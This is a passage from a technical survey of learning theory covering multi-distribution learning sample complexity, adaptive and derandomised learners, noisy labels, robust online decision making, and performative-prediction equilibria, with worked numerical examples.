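4. Let $\hat Q$ be optimal for the samples and $Q^*$ optimal for the true game. For every source $i$,

$$\ell(\hat Q,i)\;\le\;\hat\ell(\hat Q,i)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\max_j\hat\ell(Q^*,j)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\max_j\ell(Q^*,j)+2\varepsilon .$$

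So $\hat Q$ is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best guarantee. (If the true game has no optimal mixture, one that is as close to optimal as we like will do for $Q^*$.)

If $H$ is finite, Hoeffding's inequality gives an explicit sample size. With 1,000 hypotheses, 50 sources, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, it requires $\ln(2\cdot 50\cdot 1000/0.05)/(2\cdot 0.05^2)$, or about 2,900, examples from each source, for a total of about 145,000.

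The guarantee covers these sources and all mixtures of them, but not a fifty-first hospital with different patients.

### Sampling where it is needed

This proof uses on the order of $kd/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total, ignoring logarithms. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) notes that estimating all the losses at once requires that many. *Open Problem* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) adds that any learner using a dataset collected in advance needs that many too. Any of the sources may turn out to be the difficult one, so the learner has to collect enough examples from each.

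A learner that can decide as it goes along where to draw the next example needs far fewer. Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab, Ariel Procaccia and Mingda Qiao showed this in 2017 for the case in which some hypothesis in $H$ is right on every source. Learning a single source then takes of order $d/\varepsilon$ examples, so learning each separately takes $kd/\varepsilon$. Their approach, as Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) describe it in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, works in rounds:

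1. Pool examples from all sources that are still unlearned, and find a hypothesis with average error at most $\varepsilon/2$ on the pool. This takes of order $d/\varepsilon$ examples, however many sources there are.
2. At most half of the sources can have error above $\varepsilon$, or the average would exceed $\varepsilon/2$. Test the hypothesis on each source, with of order $1/\varepsilon$ examples per test, to find out which ones it handles.
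3. Set those sources aside and repeat with the rest.

With fifty sources, the method takes at most six rounds, and the total number of samples is of order $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ up to logarithms. This version gives different sources different hypotheses, but Blum and colleagues achieved the same rate with a single classifier for all of them. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou (2018), in *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*, estimated that the original method needs about $(\ln k)^2$ times as many samples as the hardest single source. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, reduced this factor to $\ln k$ and proved that it can't be lower in general when $k$ is at most polynomial in $d$.

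### Play between a learner and a sampler

If no hypothesis is right everywhere, the learner can't set sources aside in this way, because it doesn't know the lowest error achievable on each one. In 2022 Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao instead let the two players of the game direct the sampling. As Awasthi and colleagues describe the method, the learner runs Hedge over the hypotheses. The adversary becomes a sampler that chooses each round's source using Exp3, a relative of Hedge for players who see only the result of their own choice. In every round the learner draws one example from the chosen source to update its weights, and the sampler draws another to estimate the learner's loss.

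A single example gives a very rough estimate of a loss, but the errors average out over many rounds. The learner needs of order $\ln|H|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for low regret, and the sampler needs of order $k\ln k/\varepsilon^2$. Both players learn from the same rounds, so the total number of rounds is of order the sum of these two terms, $(\ln|H| + k\ln k)/\varepsilon^2$, rather than their product.

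For an infinite class, the learner must first replace $H$ with a finite list of representative hypotheses. This takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples from each of the $k$ sources, which brings back a $dk/\varepsilon$ term. Awasthi and colleagues avoided the list by training a new best response to the sampler's current mixture in every round. But each round then needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ fresh examples, and there are about $\ln(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so the total is on the order of $d/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

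They also found that some sequences of sources force any learner to use of order $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples before its average regret falls to $\varepsilon$. A proof of a better bound must therefore show that the sampler won't produce such a sequence.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, gave such a proof. Their sampler runs Hedge over the $k$ sources, and their learner answers the sampler's weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ with the hypothesis that has the lowest weighted error on all the examples collected so far. For old examples to be safe to reuse, the number from each source must be at least $w_i$ times a number of order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. The learner therefore draws new examples only when the weight of some source has doubled since the last time. The size of the dataset is then of order

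$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}\;\sum_{i=1}^k\max_t w_i^t ,$$

where $w_i^t$ is the weight of source $i$ in round $t$.

If the sampler concentrated on each hospital in turn, every maximum would be near 1, the sum would be near $k$, and the saving would disappear. Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum grows only like a power of $\ln k$ and the other logarithms in the problem. Under mild conditions, a source needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to rise from weight 1/8 to weight 1/4. At most eight sources can have weight 1/8 or more at once, and the algorithm runs for only about $\ln(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so only on the order of $\ln k$ sources ever reach weight 1/4. This argument gives too loose a bound for small weights, so the proof groups sources whose weights rise together.

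Peng reached nearly the same rate independently, using the fact that Hedge needs fewer rounds if the losses in each round lie in a narrow range. Peng starts with a method that uses $(d+k)/\varepsilon^4$ samples and runs it at the coarser accuracy $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This takes only $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ samples and finds hypotheses whose losses are all at most about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ above the optimum. Peng then raises the very low losses, which a further test makes safe, so that all the losses lie in a narrow range. Hedge now needs about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the total falls to $(d+k)/\varepsilon^3$ samples. Repeating the construction with the improved method lowers the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ to 8/3, then to 5/2, and eventually as close to 2 as desired. However, Peng's algorithm takes exponential time, whereas Zhang and colleagues need only a routine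 that finds the hypothesis with the fewest weighted errors on a dataset.

For $d=100$ and $k=50$, the rates give the following numbers of examples, without constants and logarithms:

| Method | Rate | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples fixed in advance | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 500,000 | 50 million |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2+dk/\varepsilon$ | 65,000 | 2 million |
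| Awasthi and colleagues | $d/\varepsilon^4+k/\varepsilon^2$ | about 1 million | 10 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 15,000 | 1.5 million |

Sampling adaptively thus reduces the number of examples by a factor of 33 compared with fixing the samples in advance, but this factor compares only growth rates and ignores constant factors. With the constants that Zhang and colleagues specify for their algorithm, the first round alone would draw more than eight trillion examples at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

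### How often the plan has to change

Adaptive sampling is inconvenient. For example, hospitals would rather send their data once than answer a new request every day. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies how many rounds of requests are necessary.

When some hypothesis is right on every source, a learner with $r$ rounds needs about $dk^{c/r}/\varepsilon$ examples, where $c$ is between 1 and 2. To illustrate the hard case, suppose that of 100 sources, one takes 10,000 examples to learn, ten take 1,000 each, and 89 take 100 each, and that examples from one source reveal nothing about the others. A learner with three rounds draws 100 examples from every source, then 1,000 from each of the eleven it hasn't learned, then 10,000 from the last, for a total of 31,000. With two rounds, it could draw 1,000 from every source and then 10,000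 from the hardest, for a total of 110,000. With one round, it needs 10,000 from every source, for a total of a million.

When no hypothesis is right everywhere, about $\sqrt k$ rounds are enough to achieve the rate $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. For 50 sources and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about seven rounds, while the method of Zhang and colleagues can take about $\ln(k)/\varepsilon^2$, or 39,000 (again ignoring constants and logarithms). Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that the number of rounds must grow like some power of $k$ in an abstract optimisation problem that covers most existing algorithms, so doing much better would take a new kind of algorithm.

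### One classifier instead of a mixture

These algorithms produce a mixture of hypotheses, and a hospital may object to a diagnosis that depends on a random draw. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, show that drawing one hypothesis and using it for every patient can be worse than using the mixture by a factor of $k$. This happens in the three-by-three example when it is extended to $k$ inputs and each input is treated as a source.

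Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner that must output a single member of $H$ again needs on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples in the worst case, which eliminates the whole reduction in sample size.

Larsen and colleagues therefore allow any fixed classifier, inside or outside $H$. The answer depends on whether the sources agree about labels. Suppose there are three inputs, and each pair of inputs has two sources. Both sources draw an input from the pair at random, but one always labels it positive and the other always labels it negative. A learner that chooses labels by tossing a fair coin has error 1/2 on all six sources. A fixed classifier must give two of the three inputs the same label, so it has error 1 on the source that gives that pair the opposite label.

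With more inputs and larger groups, a fixed labelling that splits every group evenly may exist, and it would have error 1/2 everywhere. Finding one is a problem called discrepancy minimisation. With $n$ inputs and $n$ groups, it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which every group can be split evenly from those in which every labelling leaves some group unbalanced by at least a constant times $\sqrt n$. A learner that always found a nearly optimal fixed classifier could distinguish these two cases, so no such learner can be efficient under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms. This holds even if the learner knows all the sources exactly and can easily find the best hypothesis for any one dataset.

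The difficulty disappears for finite input sets if every input has the same label probabilities in all sources, as in the game where the adversary controls only the input. Larsen and colleagues draw a separate hypothesis from the mixture for each input and permanently fix its answer there. The error on a source is then a sum of many independent contributions, so it is close to the mixture's error if no single input contributes much. The algorithm first samples each source to find the common inputs, which need separate treatment. It uses on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ extra examples, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

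An adversary who can choose only among the sources gains nothing from inspecting the resulting classifier, but one who can send individual inputs may still find some that it gets wrong. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether, ignoring computation time, a fixed classifier can be learned from as few samples as a mixture when labels disagree.

### Noisy labels

Minimising the worst loss over sources may be a mistake if some sources are noisier than others. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem. Under squared error, the loss on a source is the predictor's squared distance from the true average label plus the variance of the labels, which no predictor can reduce. Suppose that variance is 0.25 at hospital A and zero at hospital B. A predictor with squared distance 0 at A and 0.2 at B has worst loss 0.25, while a predictor with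 squared distance 0.01 at both has worst loss 0.26. The learner therefore chooses the first, although the second is much closer to the truth at B and hardly worse at A.

Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang proposed in 2022 to instead subtract from each source's loss the lowest loss that any hypothesis achieves on that source. This only shifts each source's losses by a constant, so the minimax theorem still applies, and in the example the learner now picks the better predictor. But the learner has to estimate the constants, and Agarwal and Zhang's method does this by training a separate model for every source. Hastings and colleagues reach the same solution for squared error through a different objective. In their experiments with neural networks, their method performed comparably to Agarwal and Zhang's and took less computation.

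Noise also affects how many examples the learner needs. When labels are perfect, halving the error roughly doubles the cost, since the rate is $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For a single source this fast rate survives moderate noise. Hanashiro and colleagues asked whether it also survives for $k$ sources that share a best classifier in $H$, where each label is wrong with a probability bounded below 1/2. They proved that with a noise level of 1/4, every algorithm needs at least of order

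$$\frac d\varepsilon+k\cdot\min\Big\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\,\frac d\varepsilon\Big\}$$

examples, even if it may give each source its own classifier.

In the method of Blum and colleagues, the learner needs the extra examples to test which sources a hypothesis handles. A few hundred examples can distinguish an error of 0% from 1%, but distinguishing 25% from 26% takes on the order of 10,000. The learner can avoid this test only by learning each source separately, which takes $d/\varepsilon$ examples per source. With $d=100$, $k=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 6,000 examples, compared with 50,000 for separate learning. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ it gives about 5 million, the same as separate learning, whereas learning from perfect labels would take only 150,000. If the learner must match the unknown lowest error on each source, as in Agarwal and Zhang's objective, it needs on the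 order of $k\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ more examples.

Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, consider a single predictor whose excess error must be low on many overlapping groups. They identify a condition on each group, weaker than perfect labels, under which the excess error falls like $1/n$ with $n$ examples instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The same predictor keeps the slower rate on groups that fail the condition, and it can be learned without knowing which groups those are. This is compatible with the lower bound of Hanashiro and colleagues, which also allows a fast rate in $\varepsilon$ if the learner uses $d/\varepsilon$ examples for every source.

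### Sets of distributions from which nature chooses afresh

So far each source has stayed the same while the learner sampled it. A robot that works among people can describe its own movements with fixed probabilities, but the people may behave differently every day, partly in response to its past actions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that knows only limits on such behaviour.

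In each of $T$ rounds, the learner takes an action $a$, sees an observation $o$ and receives a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A *model* $M$ assigns to every action a closed convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. Nature may pick any distribution from this set, a different one each round if it likes, and may base its choice on everything that has happened. The learner has a class $\mathcal M$ of models and knows that nature obeys at least one of them, but not which. What it could guarantee if it knew $M$ is

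$$v(M)=\max_a\;\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\;\mathbb E_{o\sim\mu}\,r(a,o).$$

Regret is $T\,v(M)$ minus the expected total reward under the worst behaviour that $M$ allows. If nature's behaviour is better for the learner than this worst case, the learner may earn more than $v(M)$ per round.

Comparing the learner with the best action in hindsight would be too demanding. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022) relates the difficulty of doing well by that standard to the class of all mixtures of the learner's models. This class is no larger than the original class of models for simple choices among slot machines, but it can be exponentially harder to learn for tasks with several steps and changing states.

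The sets also help with a weakness of ordinary models. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a learner whose models all treat observations as independent from round to round. The learner takes a bad action for as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. It has low regret under every one of its models because they all make a long alternation very unlikely, but if the observations really do alternate forever, it takes the bad action forever. Suppose we add the model that allows any sequence of observations. The alternating sequence is consistent with this model, and if rewards depend only on the action, $v(M)$ is the reward of the good action. A learner with low regret on the enlarged class therefore can't keep taking the bad action while the observations alternate.

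Appel and Kosoy's bound depends on a one-round game. Suppose the learner currently predicts the distribution $\bar M(a)$ after action $a$, with expected reward $\bar f(a)$. It picks a distribution $p$ over actions, and an adversary picks weights $\mu$ on models that add up to at most 1. The value of the game is

$$\min_p\;\max_\mu\;\Big\{\mathbb E_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[v(M)-\bar f(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb E_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\,D^2\big(\bar M(a),M(a)\big)\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

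where $D$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, from the prediction to the nearest member of the set. The value is high if some model promises much more than the learner expects to earn and the learner's actions can't reveal whether that model is true. Its maximum over all predictions is the *decision-estimation coefficient*, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$. An algorithm that plays the best $p$ in every round has regret at most

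$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\beta$ limits the total squared distance of the predictions from a true model and $\alpha$ limits how far they overstate the reward in total. Each limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Both limits are necessary. If a true model implies only that an action's average reward is at least 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 never violates it, even if the reward is 0.8 every time. To make predictions, Appel and Kosoy simulate a betting market. Each model is a bettor that profits if it is true and the market's prediction lies far outside its sets. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits if the market overstates the reward. The algorithm sets the market's odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can then profit indefinitely, which limits both kinds of error. With 1,000 models, 10,000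 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, $\beta$ is about 12 and $\alpha$ about 470, so the last two terms of the bound come to 0.067 per round.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. If $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm has regret of order $T^q$ for any $q<1$. If $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ shrinks like some power of $\varepsilon$ and the prediction errors grow more slowly than $T^p$ for some $p<1$, their algorithm has regret of order $T^q$ for some $q<1$. The bounds don't determine the exact exponent. For instance, when $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound is about $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is about $T^{1/2}$.

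One application is to repeated episodes of $L$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where nature chooses the next state from a set. The regret bound over $T$ episodes is of order $L\sqrt{S^3AT}$ up to logarithmic factors, while the best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. The earlier bound depends less on the number of states, so with rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller only after about $S^7A$ episodes, or 40 million for ten states and four actions. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can have regret of order $\sqrt T$.

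## Adversaries that react to the hypothesis: fixed points and guarantees

In Appel and Kosoy's model, nature can react to the learner in any way that the known limits allow. Many adversaries are more predictable. For example, a company that changes its spam filter may have a fair idea of how spammers will rewrite their messages. Suppose the adversary follows a fixed rule $f$, so that inputs come from the distribution $f(w)$ once the learner has deployed hypothesis $w$. Deploying a hypothesis changes the inputs, so the learner can't just pick the best one for today's inputs. It can instead look for a $w$ that is a best response to $f(w)$, so that the learner has no reason to switch after the adversary reacts.

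### When such a hypothesis exists

*Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning* sets out to prove that one exists under three assumptions:

- The hypotheses form a non-empty, compact and convex set $W$ of vectors, such as all weights of a linear model between $-10$ and $10$.
- The loss $\ell(w,x)$ is convex in $w$. (If labels are random, their probabilities must vary continuously with $x$.)
- The rule $f$ is continuous, so a small change in $w$ changes the distribution of inputs only slightly.

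Let $L(v,w)=\mathbb E_{x\sim f(w)}\,\ell(v,x)$ be the expected loss of hypothesis $v$ on the inputs the adversary chooses in response to $w$, and let $B(w)$ be the set of $v$ that minimise $L(v,w)$. We want a *fixed point*, a hypothesis $w^*$ in $B(w^*)$.

If $W$ is the interval $[0,1]$ and each $B(w)$ is a single number that varies continuously with $w$, the graph of $B$ runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where $B(w)=w$. Kakutani's theorem extends this to more dimensions and to sets of best responses, under three conditions on $B$.

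1. *Every $B(w)$ is non-empty.* A continuous function on a compact set has a minimum.
2. *Every $B(w)$ is convex.* An average of convex losses is convex, and the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set.
3. *Limits of best responses are best responses.* Suppose $w_k\to w$ and $v_k\to v$, with each $v_k$ in $B(w_k)$. Then $L(v_k,w_k)\le L(u,w_k)$ for every $u$ in $W$. If $L$ is continuous in both arguments together, the inequality survives in the limit, so $L(v,w)\le L(u,w)$ and $v$ belongs to $B(w)$. Berge's maximum theorem contains this result.

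Conditions 1 and 3 both rely on continuity of the loss, which the post does not assume before applying Berge's theorem. Convexity is not a substitute. With $W=[0,1]$ and a single input, let the loss be $w$ for $w>0$ and 1 for $w=0$. This loss is convex but has no minimum, so there is no best response. A discontinuity in $x$ can also rule out a fixed point. Let the loss be $(w-1)^2$ on inputs below 1/2 and $w^2$ on the others, and let the adversary answer $w$ with the input $x=w$. The best response is then 1 to any $w$ below 1/2 and 0 to any other $w$, so no $w$ is a best response to itself.

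Assuming that the loss is continuous in $w$ and $x$ together repairs the proof, at least if the set of inputs is compact. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies models whose deployment changes the data, uses the same argument and states this assumption explicitly.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, which rules out the set of weight settings as $W$. We can instead let $W$ be the set of mixtures of finitely many networks, because expected loss is linear in the mixture and therefore convex and continuous. The adversary then has to react to the mixture, not to the network the learner draws from it.

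### What a fixed point guarantees

Because $w^*$ is a best response to $f(w^*)$,

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim f(w^*)}\,\ell(w^*,x)\;=\;\min_{w\in W}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim f(w^*)}\,\ell(w,x)\;\le\;\sup_P\,\min_{w\in W}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,\ell(w,x)\;=\;\underline V .$$

So if every distribution has a hypothesis with loss at most $\varepsilon$, the fixed point has loss at most $\varepsilon$ on the inputs the adversary chooses in response to it. This holds for every continuous $f$, whatever the adversary's goal. For example, it covers a spammer who wants sales and doesn't care about the filter's error rate itself.

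The inequality gives no bound on inputs that $f(w^*)$ does not produce. In the guessing game, where the adversary picks a target $x$ in $[0,1]$ and the loss is $|w-x|$, suppose $f$ always picks 0. The fixed point is $w^*=0$, with loss 0. If the adversary picks 1 instead, the loss is 1, although a guess of 1/2 would have limited it to 1/2. A developer who trains a filter against one known attack similarly risks high loss on other attacks.

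We would get a full guarantee if $f$ always produced the worst input for $w$. The left side of the inequality would then be the worst-case loss of $w^*$, which would be at most the sup-inf value. But the worst input usually jumps as $w$ changes, so $f$ is not continuous. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with squared error, in which the target is 1 if the forecast $w$ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This is always a worst target for the forecast. The best response to target 1 is to forecast 1, and the best response to target 0 is to forecast 0, so there is no fixed point.

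### Softening the worst response

We can make the worst response continuous by letting the adversary prefer bad inputs without always choosing the very worst. Let there be $n$ inputs, let the loss be continuous in $w$, and let $f(w)$ give input $x_i$ the probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell(w,x_i)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\ell(w,x_j)/\tau},$$

where $\tau>0$ controls the softening. With $\tau=0.01$, an input whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's is about 148 times as likely. These probabilities vary continuously with $w$, so a fixed point exists.

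Softening costs the adversary little. Taking logarithms gives $\ell(w,x_i)=\tau\ln Z+\tau\ln p_i$, and averaging over the inputs gives

$$\sum_i p_i\,\ell(w,x_i)\;=\;\tau\ln Z\;-\;\tau\sum_i p_i\ln\frac1{p_i}.$$

The first term on the right is at least $\max_i\ell(w,x_i)$, because $Z$ includes the term for the worst input. The last sum is the entropy of the distribution, which is at most $\ln n$. So the adversary's expected loss is within $\tau\ln n$ of the worst. Combining this with the inequality for fixed points, we get

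$$\max_i\,\ell(w^*,x_i)\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\,\ell(w^*,x_i)+\tau\ln n\;\le\;\underline V+\tau\ln n ,$$

with the $p_i$ taken at $w^*$. For 1,000 inputs and $\tau=0.01$, the extra term is 0.069.

This bound covers each of the $n$ inputs separately, so it holds against any adversary limited to them. The learner can invent the softened rule to define $w^*$, so the rule doesn't have to describe a real opponent.

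In the earlier game with two inputs, $h_1$ has losses 0 and 0.9 on $x_1$ and $x_2$, $h_2$ has losses 0.6 and 0, and the value is 0.36. Let $W$ be the set of mixtures of $h_1$ and $h_2$. At a fixed point the learner mixes the two hypotheses, so both must be best responses, which requires the adversary to choose $x_1$ with probability 0.6 and $x_2$ with probability 0.4. The softened adversary does this only if the mixture's loss on $x_1$ exceeds its loss on $x_2$ by $\tau\ln 1.5$. With $\tau=0.1$, the learner plays $h_1$ with probability 0.373 and has losses 0.376 and 0.336. Its worst-case loss exceeds the value by 0.016, which is within the bound of 0.069. With $\tau=0.01$, the excess is less than 0.002.

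Since the bound holds for every $\tau>0$, the inf-sup value is at most the sup-inf value, and the two are equal. If $W$ is the set of mixtures of finitely many hypotheses, this is von Neumann's theorem, proved here with a fixed point instead of a separating hyperplane or a regret bound. Because $W$ is compact, the fixed points have a limit point in $W$ as $\tau \to 0$, and the worst-case loss of that limit point equals this common value.

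Freund and Schapire's adversary already uses softened weights. When it reweights inputs with step $s$, an input's weight after $T$ rounds is $e^{s\times\text{total loss}}$. This is the softened response to an equal mixture of the learner's $T$ hypotheses, with $\tau=1/(sT)$. The adversary becomes less soft as $T$ grows, because $\tau$ shrinks.

With infinitely many inputs, $\ln n$ is infinite and the bound is useless, but the learner can define the softened adversary on a grid. Softening on the grid adds $\tau\ln n$ to the earlier grid bound. For the grid on the ten-dimensional cube, $\ln n$ is only about 30, so with $\tau=0.0017$ the softening adds about 0.05, as much as the grid itself adds. The sum in $Z$ would still need a term for every grid point.

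### An equilibrium that maximises the loss

*Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning* warns that a fixed point need not minimise the loss, because some other hypothesis may provoke easier inputs. We can test this on a small example. The learner announces a forecast $w$ between 0 and 1, the target is 0 or 1, and the loss is the squared error. The rule $f$ consists of one number for each forecast, the probability $p(w)$ that the target is 1. If this probability is $p$, a forecast $v$ has expected loss

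$$(v-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

so the best response is $v=p$, and a forecast is an equilibrium if $w=p(w)$.

Let $p(w)=0.1+0.8w$. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that behaves rather like this. It charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. The only equilibrium is $w=0.5$. The loss of each forecast on the targets it provokes is $0.1+0.6\,w(1-w)$:

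| Forecast | Probability of target 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The equilibrium has the highest loss of all forecasts, two and a half times that of $w=0$. A learner who starts at 0 and retrains after every reaction moves towards it. With forecast 0, a tenth of the targets are 1, so the learner switches to 0.1, which would reduce the loss from 0.10 to 0.09 if the targets stayed the same. But the new forecast raises the probability that a target is 1 to 0.18, and the loss rises to 0.154. The next forecasts are 0.18 and 0.244, with losses of 0.189 and 0.211.

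With a hostile rule, by contrast, the equilibrium is optimal. Let $p(w)=1-w$, so the target farther from the forecast is more likely. The only equilibrium is again $w=0.5$, but the loss of a forecast is now $0.25+3(w-0.5)^2$, which is smallest there. The adversary always puts at least half of the probability on the worse target, so the loss is at least the average over the two targets, $\frac12\big(w^2+(1-w)^2\big)$, which is never below 1/4.

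Against the softened worst response, an equilibrium's loss is always within $\tau\ln n$ of optimal. This adversary produces a loss within $\tau\ln n$ of the loss on the worst input, so every hypothesis has loss at least $\overline V-\tau\ln n$ against it. The equilibrium has loss at most $\underline V$, which equals $\overline V$. The post's caveat therefore matters when the adversary's reaction sometimes helps the learner, as when a low forecast makes the bank's customers default less often.

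In the bank example, the better forecast depends on how far the learner trusts the rule. The forecast 0 has loss 0.1 if $p(w)=0.1+0.8w$ holds, but loss 1 if the target turns out to be 1. The forecast 0.5 has loss 0.25 on either target, which is the lowest loss any forecast can guarantee. The equilibrium is also 0.5, but this is a coincidence. If the rule is $p(w)=0.1+0.4w$, the equilibrium is 1/6, and its loss on target 1 is about 0.69.

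Even when an equilibrium is optimal, retraining may not find it. Under the hostile rule, a learner who starts at 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever, with loss 1 every time. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier, in which the learner and an attacker take turns playing best responses, may also fail to converge in their game. This can happen even though the game has a unique equilibrium and the classifier there is robust.

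### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model provokes. They call it *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that it provokes itself. In the bank example, the forecast 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, count adversarial attacks as a case of this setting and note that neither property implies the other.

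*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates stable and optimal models to the order of moves. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where the learner takes the current distribution as given, while an optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the learner commits first and anticipates the reaction. The inf-sup value is the loss of an optimal model when the reaction is always the worst one.

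The strength of the data's reaction determines both whether retraining converges and whether the resulting model is good. Suppose a change of one unit in $w$ moves the distribution by at most $\sigma$, measured by the average distance that probability mass must move. Let $\gamma$ be a lower bound on the curvature of the loss in $w$, and let $\beta$ be an upper bound on how fast its gradient changes with $w$ and with the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if $\sigma<\gamma/\beta$, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\sigma\beta/\gamma$. If $\sigma$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$, retraining can fail to converge. Just beyond this threshold, finding a stable model by any method is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, according to Anagnostides and colleagues.

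Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found a second threshold at half that strength. Up to $\sigma=\gamma/(2\beta)$, and under a further condition that the forecasting example meets, the loss on provoked data is a convex function of $w$, so the learner can minimise it by standard methods. Above this threshold, the loss can be non-convex. For squared error $\gamma=\beta$, so the thresholds are 1/2 and 1. The bank's rule has $\sigma=0.8$, between the two, and retraining converges to the worst forecast.

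A stable model's loss can exceed the optimal loss by an arbitrarily large amount. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the data point is $z=\sigma w$ and the loss is $-\beta wz+\gamma w^2/2$, which may be negative. The only stable model is $w=0$, with loss 0. With $\beta=\gamma=1$, $\sigma=0.8$ and weights between $-10$ and $10$, a model's loss on the data it provokes is $-0.3w^2$, so the optimal models are $-10$ and $10$, with loss $-30$. Widening the range of weights increases the gap.

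If the reaction is weak, the distinction matters less. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie within $2\lambda\sigma/\gamma$ of each other, where $\lambda$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For forecasts of a 0-1 target, $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=2$, so the bound is $\sigma$. With $p(w)=0.1+0.05w$, the stable forecast is 0.105 and the optimal one is 0.083, a difference of about 0.022, which is within the bound of 0.05. With $\sigma=0.8$ the bound is uninformative, since no forecast is more than 0.5 away from the equilibrium.

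Strong reactions also make the equilibrium hard to estimate accurately. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses the same kind of rule, $p(w)=a+\sigma w$, whose equilibrium is $a/(1-\sigma)$. An error in $a$ therefore shifts the equilibrium by $1/(1-\sigma)$ times as much. When $\sigma=0.8$, this factor is five, so using 0.11 instead of 0.10 for $a$ moves the equilibrium from 0.50 to 0.55.

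Still, a learner may have to settle for stability because it is much easier to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the learner can deploy a model, collect the data and see whether another model would do better on them. To check optimality, it would need to know what data every other model would lead to. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how the data depend on the model and then minimising the predicted loss. In the bank example, a learner who knows that the rule is linear could try the forecasts 0 and 1, observe default rates of 10% and 90%, and work out the whole table.

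### Low regret without a continuous reaction

The assumption that $f$ is continuous is often unrealistic. Some American schools give extra support to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so a pupil's real chance jumps when the prediction crosses the cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the assumption by replacing the single stable model with a mixture.

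The learner runs a deterministic low-regret algorithm. In round $t$ it deploys $w_t$ and receives an input $x_t$ drawn from $f(w_t)$. After $T$ rounds it outputs the mixture that gives $w_1,\dots,w_T$ equal probability. If the regret is at most $R_T$, then for every $w$ in $W$

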